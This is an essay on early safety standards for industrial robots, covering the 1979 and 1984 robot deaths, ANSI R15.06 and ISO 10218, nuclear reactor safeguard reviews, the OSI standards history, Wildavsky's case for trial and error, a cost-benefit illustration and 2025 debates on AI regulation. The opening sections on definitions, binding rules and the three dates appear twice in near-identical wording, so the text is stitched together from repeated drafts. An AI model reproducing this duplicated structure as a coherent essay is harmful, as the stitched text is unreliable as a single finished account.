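# Early safety standards for robots and their effect on later research

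## What an early safety standard is

An early safety standard is a set of safety rules that people adopt for a machine or procedure before it has seriously hurt anyone and before anyone has measured how dangerous it is. People have long written such rules for robots. Isaac Asimov put three laws of robotics into a short story in 1942, when no machine could follow or break them. Governments and research networks drafted ethics charters for robots in the 2000s, and in 2006 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on contact between a robot and a person working beside it. Biologists also wrote rules in advance for recombinant DNA, and space scientists did the same for microbes that a probe might carry to another planet.

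It is hard to establish whether early safety standards change later research, because accidents and lawsuits can push a laboratory in the same direction as a standard. Factory robots are a useful case for defining the terms because they have a long record of injuries and standards, and those standards did not come early.

### Standards, laws, guidelines, charters and norms

A safety standard is a document, written by a committee and published by a recognised body, that sets out what a machine or procedure must satisfy to count as safe enough. According to the foreword to ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first international standard for robot safety, national standards bodies sit on a technical committee, the committee circulates a draft, and ISO publishes it if at least 75% of the member bodies that vote are in favour. In the United States, a trade association, the Robotic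 Industries Association, drafted the robot standard and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it. A standard has no force of its own, but gains some when a buyer writes it into a contract or when inspectors assess against it, as ANSI reports that regulators and auditors do with the American one.

A law comes from a legislature or ministry that can punish people for breaking it. Japan has had one for robots since June 1983, when the labour ministry added four articles on robots to its workplace safety ordinance. The safety instructor 藤森 (Fujimori) recounts this in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"). An employer must fence off a running robot, or take an equivalent measure, wherever contact could endanger a worker. The ordinance's definition of an industrial robot excludes machines still under research and development, so the robot articles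 did not apply to laboratory prototypes.

Guidelines are advice, usually from a public agency, and carry no penalty. The Japanese ministry issued one in September 1983 on choosing, installing, using and inspecting robots. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration published its Guidelines for Robotics Safety in 1987, according to EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018). These categories can overlap, since following a voluntary standard can be a way to satisfy a legal duty. Fujimori explains that in December 2013 the Japanese ministry reinterpreted the fence rule to let people and robots work together if manufacturers and installers had followed ISO's 2011 robot standards.

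A charter is a public declaration of principles by a government, company or profession. Its wording is usually too general to test a machine against, and its signatories risk little beyond their reputation. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act. It need not be written down, and colleagues enforce it, often with just a remark.

### When a rule binds

A rule binds when it stops someone from doing something they otherwise could and would do. A rule may not bind even if it has legal force or a strong norm behind it.

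A formal instruction and a workplace norm can both fail to prevent an accident, as a death in Michigan in July 1984 shows. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin investigated it for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute for workplace safety, and reported their findings in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986). The victim was a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience who had just finished a one-week course on the robot. His instructors had told him never to enter its working area while it was running, and fellow workers who had seen him do so had warned him. He went in again, over or around a safety rail, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The company then replaced the rail with a fence that closed the gaps.

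A rule can also change nothing because everyone already satisfies it. ISO advised in 1992 that a robot under the control of a hand-held programming unit should normally move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A manufacturer whose robots already moved at 200 millimetres per second in that mode would meet the limit without altering them. Conformity alone is therefore poor evidence that a rule had an effect.

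### Three dates that decide whether a rule is early

A safety standard or norm is early if a group adopts it before the machine first causes serious harm and before anyone measures the hazard. Measuring the hazard means counting injuries against the number of machines or people exposed, or finding by experiment what speed, force or dose does damage. Comparing the date of the standard with the date of the machine's first use shows whether the group had a real machine in front of it or had to imagine one.

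I think a standard must meet both conditions to count as early. A rule written after a death but before any measurement is a reaction to that death, even if its numbers are guesses, and writing a rule after good measurements have been made is ordinary engineering.

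## What an early safety standard is

An early safety standard is a set of safety rules that people adopt for a machine or procedure before it has seriously hurt anyone and before anyone has measured how dangerous it is. People have long written rules for robots this way. Isaac Asimov put three laws of robotics into a short story in 1942, before any machine existed that could obey or break them. Governments and research networks drafted ethics charters for robots in the 2000s, and in 2006 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on contact between a robot and a person working beside it. Biologists also wrote rules in advance for recombinant DNA, and space scientists did so for microbes that a probe might carry to another planet.

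It is hard to establish whether such rules change later research, because a rule, an accident and a lawsuit can all push a laboratory in the same direction. Factory robots are a useful example for defining the terms, because they have a long record of injuries and standards, and their rules were not early.

### Standards, laws, guidelines, charters and norms

A safety standard is a published document, written by a committee, in which a recognised body sets out the requirements a machine or procedure must meet to count as safe enough. According to the foreword to ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first international standard for robot safety, national standards bodies sit on a technical committee that circulates a draft, and ISO publishes the draft if at least 75% of the member bodies that vote approve it. In the United States, a trade group called the Robotic Industries Association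 developed the robot standard, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it. A standard is not binding in itself, but it gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract or when inspectors use it to assess safety, as ANSI reports that regulators and auditors do with the American standard.

A law comes from a legislature or ministry that can punish people for breaking it. Japan has had one for robots since June 1983, when the labour ministry added four articles on robots to its workplace safety ordinance, as 藤森 (Fujimori) recounts in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"). An employer must put a fence around a running robot, or take an equivalent measure, wherever contact could endanger a worker. The ordinance's definition of an industrial robot excludes machines still under research and development, so the robot articles did not apply to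 laboratory prototypes.

Guidelines are advice, usually from a public agency, and carry no penalty of their own. The Japanese ministry issued one in September 1983 on choosing, installing, using and inspecting robots. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its Guidelines for Robotics Safety in 1987, according to EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018). The categories overlap when a voluntary standard becomes one way to meet a legal duty. In December 2013, Fujimori explains, the Japanese ministry reinterpreted the fence rule to let people and robots work together if the robots were designed, manufactured and installed to ISO's 2011 standards.

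A charter is a public declaration of principles by a government, company or profession. It is usually worded too generally to test a machine against, and its signatories risk little beyond their reputation. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act. It need not be written down, and colleagues enforce it, often with just a remark.

### When a rule binds

A rule binds when it stops someone from doing something they could and otherwise would do. Neither legal force nor a strong norm guarantees this.

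A safety rule can fail to change what a worker does, as a death in Michigan in July 1984 shows. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the case for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute for workplace safety. A die-cast operator with 15 years' experience had recently finished a week's course on the robot. His instructors had told him not to enter its working area while it ran, and fellow workers had seen him do it and warned him. Neither the formal instruction nor the norm among his fellow workers stopped him from going in again. He went past a safety rail, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The company then replaced the rail with a fence that closed the gaps.

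Manufacturers can also conform fully to a rule without changing anything. ISO advised in 1992 that a robot controlled from a hand-held programming unit should normally move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A manufacturer whose robots already moved at 200 millimetres per second in that mode would meet the limit without changing them.

### The three dates

A safety standard or norm is early if a group adopts it before the machine it covers has caused serious harm and before anyone has measured the hazard. Measuring means counting injuries against the number of machines or people exposed, or finding by experiment what speed, force or dose does damage. A rule adopted after a death is a reaction, even if its numbers are guesses, and one adopted when good measurements exist is ordinary engineering. Classifying a rule therefore requires the dates of the first serious harm and the first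 measurement. The date of the machine's first use is also needed, to show whether the rule was written for a real machine or an imagined one.

The hazard should also be described narrowly. A robot that crushes someone who has climbed into its cage poses a different hazard from one that bumps a worker at a shared bench, and we can infer little about one hazard from the dates for the other.

### Factory robots: rules that came late

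Industrial robots entered American factories in 1961. The first one in a car plant took parts out of a die-casting press that year, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023).

Researchers next measured how often robots injured people, before any death that the records agree on. A survey of Swedish steelworkers' union members covered about 270 robots from January 1976 to June 1978 and found 15 injuries, which the Swedish investigators considered a low number. Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982) disagreed in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, a technical note from the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute. They calculated that 15 injuries in 30 months is six a year, or one a year for every 45 robots. Power presses, the machines with the worst record in Japan, injured one person a year for every 50 presses. They cautioned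 that the two rates came from different countries, but the comparison was enough to show that robots were not obviously safer than the machines around them.

The first recorded death caused by a robot occurred on 25 January 1979, when the arm of a one-ton parts-retrieval robot struck Robert Williams in the head at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* gives the date and place. Older official accounts conflict with this. The US Centers for Disease Control's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* describes the 1984 Michigan death as the first documented American case, as do Sanderson and colleagues. Almost forty years later, Layne, writing from the same institute, put the first in 1979.

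The accounts probably conflict because people did not agree on what a robot was. Williams died in an automated storage system, and an investigator looking for a reprogrammable arm could easily have missed the case. Counts of robots from the time also differ widely. CDC reported 6,200 robots in American workplaces in 1982, or 22% of the world total, which implies about 28,000 worldwide. Kawaguchi and colleagues counted more than 90,000 in Japan alone, and noted that some Americans counted only the more sophisticated machines as robots.

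Japan's best-known early robot death came in July 1981, when a robot arm crushed Kenji Urada while he was attending to faulty equipment at a Kawasaki plant. It may not have been the country's first. In *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a 1987 Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, a Labour Ministry official counted ten deaths in the previous nine years, or since around 1978.

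Formal rules came only after all of this. Japan's ordinance dates from 1983, and Fujimori traces it directly to the Urada case. The catalogue entry for ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1986) dates the standard, R15.06, to 13 June 1986. This was 25 years after first use and seven years after Williams's death. ISO 10218 followed on 15 January 1992. (ANSI's own history of the standard dates the ISO series from 2006, when Part 1 of a later, divided version appeared.) The introduction to ISO 10218 describes the hazards as "well recognized" and does not claim to have anticipated them.

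An early standard had been possible. Sanderson and colleagues list a paper that Sugimoto gave at a Tokyo symposium in 1977, two years before Williams died, and its title refers to draft safety requirements for industrial robots. Yet in 1982 Kawaguchi and colleagues wrote that there were still no rules for using robots safely and that plants relied on their own judgement. The definition therefore requires that a standard was adopted, because nobody is obliged to follow a draft in a conference volume.

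Safety rules written late can still contain guesses. The American draft of 1984 required every robot capable of hazardous motion to have a slow speed, but Sanderson and colleagues pointed out that no experiment had yet determined what slow speed was safe. ISO's figure of 250 millimetres per second came in 1992.

Safety rules often come this late. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* lists boiler regulation after a shoe-factory explosion in 1905, sprinkler and exit rules after the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, and lifeboat rules after the Titanic. These examples were picked to argue for earlier regulation, so they can't show how often rules come before a disaster, but they do suggest that robot standards were not unusual in this.

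### How the American standard grew

R15.06 began as a short document. Later editions have multiplied its length almost 27 times.

| Edition | Pages | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 15 | First US robot safety standard |
| 1999 | 75 | Manufacture, rebuilding and installation |
| 2012 | 162 | Adopts both parts of ISO 10218 |
| 2025, Parts 1 and 2 | 374 | Adopts the revised ISO 10218 |
| 2025, with Part 3 | 403 | Adds requirements for users |

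A 1992 edition falls between the first two rows. The 1999 edition mattered most for what followed. Fryman (2012) recalls in *New 2012 Edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06 About to be Approved* that its drafters immediately began work on replacing the international standard. They used their own text as the "seed" because ISO's 1992 requirements were hardly similar to theirs. The United States adopted the new international standard as its national standard in 2012.

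Some of the later growth comes from incorporating existing documents. A3 (2025), the trade association that absorbed the Robotic Industries Association, lists several that were added to the new edition, including guidance on robots that work alongside people. Part 3 is new, and American and Canadian experts wrote it because ISO's robot standards do not cover the duties of users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (2026).

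### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard explanation for why rules are not written sooner is the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and controlling it is expensive and slow.

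Both halves fit factory robots, though the second fits only loosely. In 1961 a designer could have changed almost anything about the machine but had no injuries to learn from. By the 1980s injuries had been recorded, and tens of thousands of robots were in use. The Michigan plant had bought its robot second-hand and added safeguards afterwards. One of these, the steel pole, was meant to stop the arm if it swung out of control, but it created the gap in which the operator died. Sanderson and colleagues warned of this problem with workstations that owners buy without safeguards and protect later. Even so, a fence can be put around an existing robot, whereas late control costs far more when the rule concerns the design of the machine itself.

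### What would show that a rule shaped research

An early safety standard can be said to have affected later research only if researchers' work changed after it appeared and accidents, law and cost do not explain the change. The standard must also have constrained researchers, so that some gave up or altered something they would otherwise have done.

The before-and-after comparison has to account for safety technology that existed before the standard. Sanderson and colleagues, who finished their paper in 1985, knew of an American manufacturer with a system that reversed a robot when it hit an obstacle, so finding such robots in 1990 would not by itself show that the 1986 standard had an effect. By 1985 NIOSH was also sponsoring a sensor that combined a light curtain, a pressure mat and ultrasound to detect people entering a robot's range.

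The larger difficulty in judging a standard's influence is that later safety research could have other causes. Deaths had given engineers a reason to work on safety before ANSI published a robot safety standard, and so had the risk of lawsuits. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that a jury ordered the maker of the robot that killed Williams to pay his family $10 million, after the family argued that the machine lacked even a warning noise. The influence of an early rule is easier to study because no accident has happened yet, though law and cost can still be rival explanations.

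Evidence that a standard was binding is the scarcest kind. A researcher can cite a standard in a paper's introduction without changing the work to comply with it. An abandoned design, a request for an exemption or a slower robot built at some expense would be much stronger evidence. Even then the motive would be uncertain, since people may follow a rule because an inspector checks or because they have come to think it right.

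Researchers may follow an early rule and find it useful, either because the hazard proves real or because the rule gives them a workable target. They may follow it for years and then learn that it was needless, or they may ignore it. A later committee may also replace it, as Fryman's colleagues replaced ISO's 1992 text, though a replaced rule may have been useful before then. Useful and needless rules are easy to confuse from outside, because in both cases people obey and nobody gets hurt. Telling them apart requires a measurement of the hazard, which the people who wrote the rule did not have.

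## Arguments for and against setting robot safety rules early

People who write rules for a machine before it has hurt anyone have no measurements of the hazard, so they need another reason to act early. Advocates give four reasons: designs become expensive to change once factories depend on them, some first accidents would be too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn, a field agrees more easily while it is small and no money is at stake, and a stated rule guides researchers and earns public trust. Critics reply that drafters will choose the wrong hazards and set numerical limits that later committees cannot change. They also argue that trial and error produces safer machines than foresight does, and that written rules can give people false confidence or protect established firms.

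### Late changes and costly accidents

An engineer who is still designing a robot arm can make it lighter or give it a weaker motor at little cost. Once customers have built production lines around the arm and trained staff to use it, the same change means replacing equipment and disrupting work. This is the part of the Collingridge dilemma that concerns the difficulty of changing an established technology. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives another reason to act early, drawn from system safety, the engineering discipline that manages hazards through the design of a whole system, including its operators. He argues that safety depends on how machines, people and organisations work together, so engineers have to design it into the system, and measures added to a finished AI model may come too late.

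However, an early rule also produces designs that are expensive to change. If a committee requires the wrong kind of brake, manufacturers will build it into their machines and factories will come to depend on it. The argument for early rules is also weaker when a fence can control the hazard than when a robot shares a bench with a person and the danger comes from the weight, speed and force of its arm.

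The argument about disastrous first accidents comes from nuclear power. Factory robots injured people one at a time, and engineers could learn from each case. Early reactor designers thought it was too dangerous to learn that way. In 1947, a Reactor Safeguard Committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller began judging the safety of proposed reactors for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, a history from the present US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives Teller's explanation that engineers had to run their trials on paper because a real mistake could be a catastrophe.

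The committee asked each designer for a hazard summary report that described the worst plausible mishap, which engineers soon called the maximum credible accident, and showed that the design would prevent it or limit the damage. The committee was particularly concerned about a runaway chain reaction, a release of radioactive material after a fire, earthquake or sabotage, and leaks during normal running. It also advised the AEC to build its experimental reactors at a remote site rather than at an existing laboratory, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

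North Carolina State's reactor, the first civilian one, shows how the procedure affected a design. The college wanted to build it on a busy campus, so to satisfy the committee it proposed a "water boiler", whose chain reaction weakens sharply as the temperature rises, making a runaway very unlikely. It also added interlocks, and dense concrete shielding to discourage sabotage. The AEC approved the reactor in two steps. It allowed construction to start only after the college had dealt with the most important design questions, and it delivered the fuel only after the college had resolved the rest and passed a final inspection. The AEC could enforce these conditions because the college could not run a reactor without its fuel. The reactor started up in September 1953.

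In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, who chaired the committee's successor, Mills and Teller explain why the committee was cautious. They calculated that a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat would still contain, a day after shutdown, as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. The waste from one year's operation could raise the radioactivity of a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side to the limit of tolerance. They had no record of serious accidents from which to estimate the risk. No runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, but they attributed this to luck and did not expect it to last indefinitely.

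Few robots could do damage on that scale, so the reactor example supports early rules only for machines whose first accident could be a disaster. But people can imagine a disaster for almost any new machine. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made this point in a letter to *American Scientist* a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error* that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. He thought the steam engine would never have survived if people had demanded proof in advance that it was safe.

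It is also hard to prove that paper trials prevented disasters. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) ask why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls, and whether the country had been lucky.

### Agreement, direction and trust

Standards committees become harder to manage once their members have products to defend. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) warns that work on AI standards may become more contentious with time, as it did in telecommunications. He adds that groups who join early can help set ground rules that other countries will accept. Robotics has similar reasons to set standards early. University laboratories can discuss a force limit as a technical question, but a company that already sells an arm that exceeds the limit has a financial interest in the answer. The biologists who met at Asilomar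 in 1975 likewise agreed on rules before they had an industry to defend.

A small group may agree easily, though, because the people who would disagree are absent. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss safety. Wallach, Gomes and colleagues recall in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* that Wallach noticed how few people there worked on engineering ethics, machine ethics or accidents in complex systems. The organisers either knew little about that work or did not give it priority. Any rules from such a meeting would have been quick to write but would have left out much of what others already knew about safety.

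Advocates also argue that a stated rule gives researchers a target. Cihon suggests that AI standards could reduce long-term risks if they led funders to move money away from opaque and unsafe methods. Reactor engineers had such a target. McCullough and colleagues describe a "fuse" that should shut down a runaway reactor automatically, resist tampering and act within about a second. Speed was the difficult part, and they expected engineers to achieve it soon. A general declaration, such as the robot ethics charters of 2007, gives an engineer much less to work with. But reactor engineers would have had good reason to want a fuse even without a committee, so the example illustrates a clear target but doesn't show that a rule was needed to produce one.

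The argument about trust applies to rivals as well as the public. Cihon expects that if laboratories publicly commit to the same standard, they will learn something about each other's practices without revealing their research. He compares this with environmental treaties. To protect the ozone layer, governments first agreed on a framework, the Vienna Convention, and then built the enforceable Montreal Protocol on it.

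Cihon himself raises the most serious problem with setting rules early. Market pressure is too weak to make researchers adopt standards for fundamental research, because such work is too far from any sale. A car manufacturer can refuse to buy a robot that does not meet a standard, but a university experiment has no customer who could refuse it. Early rules might therefore have the least effect on the people they are meant to influence. Cihon's answer is that researchers and outside groups must make a deliberate effort to spread the standards.

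### Wrong hazards

The reactor committee's procedure also shows how drafters can go wrong. Regulators and the nuclear industry carefully studied the worst equipment failures they could think of, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, whose findings appear in *Attitudes and Practices*, concluded that they had become preoccupied with these large breaks. Regulators and the industry assumed that a plant that could survive a large break was safe from smaller ones, but the failures at Three Mile Island were small. A large break needs a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it, whereas a small one may develop slowly, and its outcome may depend on what the operators do.

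Thomas Pigford disagreed about how surprising the accident was. In *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, a statement attached to the commission's findings, he pointed out that engineers had analysed and predicted accidents of this type, although he agreed that small breaks deserved more emphasis. If he was right, the engineers foresaw enough but concentrated on the wrong hazards. That is hardly more comforting for someone drafting a robot standard, who may list a hazard correctly and still concentrate on another one.

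Early discussions of AI safety missed some hazards. Algorithmic bias and the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions received little or no attention at the Puerto Rico meeting or at the first workshop that Wallach and colleagues held afterwards, but within two years both were central concerns. Dobbe makes a related complaint about the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, objecting that its 96 contributors listed risks without considering whether the list was complete or explaining how they had chosen them.

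An incomplete list of hazards can still be better than none, because a group that already meets can add to it. Wallach and colleagues believe the workshops helped researchers notice the missing hazards sooner by bringing together people who had not known of each other's work, but they concede that nobody can measure the effect. Some protective measures also work against hazards that nobody listed. For example, a fence built to protect people from a swinging arm will also protect them from a part the arm drops.

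### Numbers without measurements

A numerical limit is harder to correct than a list. Once a committee picks a number without measuring the hazard, manufacturers design controllers to meet it, test laboratories buy equipment to check it and customers write it into contracts. The result is lock-in, where all of them have a reason to keep the number even if later measurements show that it is too strict or too lax. Wildavsky thought that a government that requires today's safest practice also stops people from finding a safer one, according to *Aaron Wildavsky*, a profile by Contemporary Thinkers.

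Critics of early standards often point to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a plan for connecting computers from different manufacturers. Russell (2013) tells its history in *The Internet That Wasn't*. In 1977 British representatives asked ISO, which later published the robot standards, to set up a committee on computer networks. Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting in 1978. They divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, and planned to write detailed standards for each layer later.

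The computer scientists among the delegates wanted the network to route each packet independently, while the telephone engineers wanted it to set up a connection first. The committee included both options, which made the standard larger and more complicated. Governments supported it anyway. The US Commerce Department required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments in almost every country opposed the Internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology.

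The Internet used TCP/IP, a rival to the OSI rules that researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed and were already running. The department's research agency paid programmers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. In January 1983 it also stopped supporting its network's older rules, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. In 1989 an OSI supporter received a standing ovation for a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?", and the OSI project was over by the mid-1990s.

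Critics use OSI as a warning because its delegates were arguing over designs on paper while their rivals were learning from a working network. But historians and participants do not blame the timing alone. Russell thinks the main fault was that anyone with an interest could join the committees and obstruct them. Noel Chiappa, who took part in the events, found that account accurate but too focused on procedure. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) stresses that TCP/IP already had more users, and that a bigger network is more useful because each user can reach more people.

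OSI is a poor example of lock-in, because users abandoned it despite the government's purchasing rule. TCP/IP did become locked in, even though it was developed through trial and error, so waiting for experience does not prevent lock-in either. By 1992 its engineers were facing limits on addresses and routing that its designers had not anticipated. They defined a new version, IPv6, in 1996, but in 2013 it still carried only about 1% of Internet traffic.

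The comparison with robots is also limited because people had a reason to choose the widely used TCP/IP: they wanted to communicate with its other users. A factory gets no such benefit from buying robots with the same speed limit as the factory next door. A mistaken safety standard would therefore not lose its users to a growing rival as OSI did, and it could last much longer if a government wrote it into law.

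### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky developed his argument most fully in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* distinguishes two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means that a central authority predicts and prevents a danger before anyone suffers. Resilience is the ability to cope with a danger after it appears and to learn from it. He thought anticipation was the better strategy only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention is needed, and then act on that knowledge. Someone drafting robot rules in the 1960s could have met few of these conditions.

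Wildavsky argued in a 1979 letter that too much anticipation makes an unexpected accident more likely to be catastrophic. He reasoned that the first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and that later models are safer because users discover faults and manufacturers correct them. A rule that prevents people from trying the first models stops this process. Proving in advance that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because someone has to rule out one imagined danger after another. Small firms cannot afford this, so only large organisations with similar methods survive. In his view, these organisations may prevent more of the ordinary accidents, but they all respond to an unexpected one in the same way, probably too late, and they have already spent the resources they need to recover.

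Wildavsky did not reject anticipation altogether. In the same letter, he recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relying on resilience for the rest. In *Searching for Safety*, the Cato Institute's 1988 review of his book, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed that anticipation is difficult for unfamiliar technologies and suggested that a general ability to respond to emergencies may be more worthwhile in those cases. But he was surprised that Wildavsky disliked the American system of injury lawsuits, because compensation spreads the cost of accidents and can make new technology easier to accept. Katzman noted that the public is least willing to tolerate technologies whose costs fall on a few unlucky victims.

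The early history of factory robots shows the weakest point in Wildavsky's argument. Learning from errors works only if somebody records them and acts on them, and the official accounts of the early robot deaths conflict. The workers who were harmed also had little say in whether to learn by trial and error. McCullough and colleagues saw a similar problem with reactors. They thought that reactor staff, like workers in other industries, knowingly accept the risk, but that neighbours with no interest in the reactor do not, and that its operators have a moral duty to protect them. Robots in shops and homes likewise endanger people who never agreed to the risk, while a robot in a fenced cell mostly endangers trained staff.

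Researchers can also make errors deliberately and safely, for example by pressing a robot arm against a force sensor to find out how hard it pushes instead of waiting for it to injure someone. Wildavsky answered this point with an argument from the economist Herbert Simon, who accepted that learning from experience is costly but thought that trying to anticipate experience through research and analysis is also costly and often much less reliable. How far that applies to robots depends on the hazard. Laboratory tests can measure the force of a collision quite well, but they are less likely to reveal that experienced operators will climb over a safety rail to clear scrap.

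### False assurance and established firms

People may stop looking for a danger once they believe a rule has dealt with it. This happened before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when people took comfort from their preparations for large breaks in coolant pipes. Similarly, a plant manager might assume that a certified robot is safe and overlook the sharp part in its gripper, although the certificate covers only the arm.

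But people can also feel falsely secure without any rule. McCullough and colleagues called reactors "deceptively safe" because they ran well until someone made several serious mistakes, and they wanted operators to be as careful after ten years as on the first day. A few years without injuries could make a robotics laboratory with no rules feel just as falsely secure. A rule requiring regular checks might even help prevent this, if the people doing the checks look beyond the checklist.

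Rules can also favour the firms that help write them. Large companies can send staff to years of meetings and spread the cost of meeting a standard over many sales. A start-up with one product must deal with the same 403-page American robot standard as a manufacturer with fifty. Supporters of OSI had hoped it would weaken IBM's position, but Russell describes how IBM's representatives skilfully steered discussion at the OSI meetings to suit their company.

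IBM's influence on OSI is a good reason to watch who sits on a standards committee, but it does not show that waiting would help. IBM had that influence because it was already a dominant company when the work began. Established firms have more to protect and more money to spend in an old industry than in a young one, so they could have more influence over a late robot standard than over an early one.

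### Provisional rules and rules about process

Defenders of early rules have tried to answer these criticisms by proposing rules that are easier to revise or drop. Some would lapse unless a committee renewed them, and others would have a revision date fixed in advance. Wallach and colleagues prefer standards, laboratory practices and insurance requirements to legislation because governments find laws difficult to pass and change. They would use laws only where softer measures are not enough, for example to deter dangerous practices and protect rights.

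Revision can be slow even when a committee intends it. Thirteen years passed between the 1999 and 2012 editions of the American robot standard, and another thirteen before the 2025 edition. Few manufacturers will redesign an arm to meet a provisional limit that may disappear in two years. The committee may also have learned nothing new by the revision date unless somebody has run experiments, because an absence of accidents cannot show whether the rule was necessary.

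A committee can also avoid setting numbers it has no measurements to support by telling people what to do instead of what figure to meet. The hazard summary report required a reactor's designer to think through the worst accident and convince the committee that the reactor could withstand it, but did not specify how thick a wall should be or how fast a control rod should move. A robot committee could similarly ask a laboratory to list the ways its machine might hurt someone, test the most serious ones and publish the results. Such a rule remains usable when the machines change, and it produces the measurements a later committee would need to set a number.

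Rules about process also have weaknesses. Designers can write a report just to satisfy the reviewers, and everyone involved may imagine the same wrong accident, as Three Mile Island showed. The rules can also become very detailed. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, the American nuclear regulator can set standards for how a plant must perform and check the results, or it can specify how staff should carry out each step of construction, maintenance and operation. It does both, but relies mostly on detailed instructions. An early robot rule that required a hazard analysis could become just as detailed if each later committee added instructions on how to write one.

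### An illustration with invented numbers

Let p be the chance that a danger is real, q the chance that the rule targets it, L the loss that a well-targeted rule would prevent, and C the loss that the rule itself would cause. Setting the rule early is worthwhile if pqL is greater than C.

Suppose that p = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 5. If q = 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which exceeds the cost, so the rule is worth adopting. If q = 0.2, the benefit is 4 and the rule is not worth adopting. The decision changes at q = 0.25, but a committee that has never seen the machine hurt anyone could hardly tell a 30% chance of choosing the right hazard from a 20% chance.

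This calculation leaves out the value of waiting for information. Suppose that q = 0.3 and that a free experiment would soon show whether the danger is real. A committee that acts at once gains 6 − 5 = 1 on average, while one that waits adopts the rule only if the danger is real and gains an average of 0.2 × (30 − 5) = 5. Waiting may also improve the rule. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling AI with human-level abilities, mention the argument that later efforts will be better tuned to the technology as it develops. If waiting raised q to 0.6, the committee that waits would gain an average of 0.2 × (60 − 5) = 11.

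But people may get hurt during the wait. Let w be the share of the avoidable loss that occurs before the experiment produces a result. With q still at 0.3, waiting is worth 5 − 6w, and acting at once is better if w is more than two-thirds. Reactors and factory robots differ most in w. A reactor could do most of its possible damage in a single accident, so w may be close to 1. Robots injure people one at a time, and w stays small if someone counts the injuries and runs the experiment promptly. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the legal scholar Richard Posner took a middle position on advanced AI. He thought dedicated efforts to reduce the risk could wait, but people should gather information in the meantime.

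The calculation also assumes that a badly aimed rule only wastes money. If such a rule gives people false assurance about a real danger and causes an extra loss H, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.7 × H when q = 0.3. An H of just over 7 would cancel the whole gain from acting immediately. However, a rule that earns public trust may have some value even if the danger turns out not to exist.

The sum also doesn't show who bears C and who bears L. A manufacturer may bear most of C while workers bear most of L, so the two can disagree about a rule even if they accept the same numbers. C may also include lives, if money spent on one precaution could have saved more people elsewhere. LessWrong's *Book Review* of the nuclear history *Safe Enough?* opens with a remark by David Okrent, a former member of the reactor safeguards committee, that people who do not pursue safety cost-effectively are killing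 people.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Opponents of early AI regulation have recently focused on the harm it could do. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years, but Congress did not enact the ban. Its supporters had argued that without it the United States would lose a race with China. In the illustration's terms, they believed C was very large because it included the loss of technological leadership.

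Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, reports these positions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues against them. He does not dispute that AI raises national security problems, but he denies that weaker rules would solve them. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up safeguards for speed would not keep its lead for long. He also argues that good regulation often helps companies, because they can plan around clear rules but hesitate when they do not know what they will be liable for.

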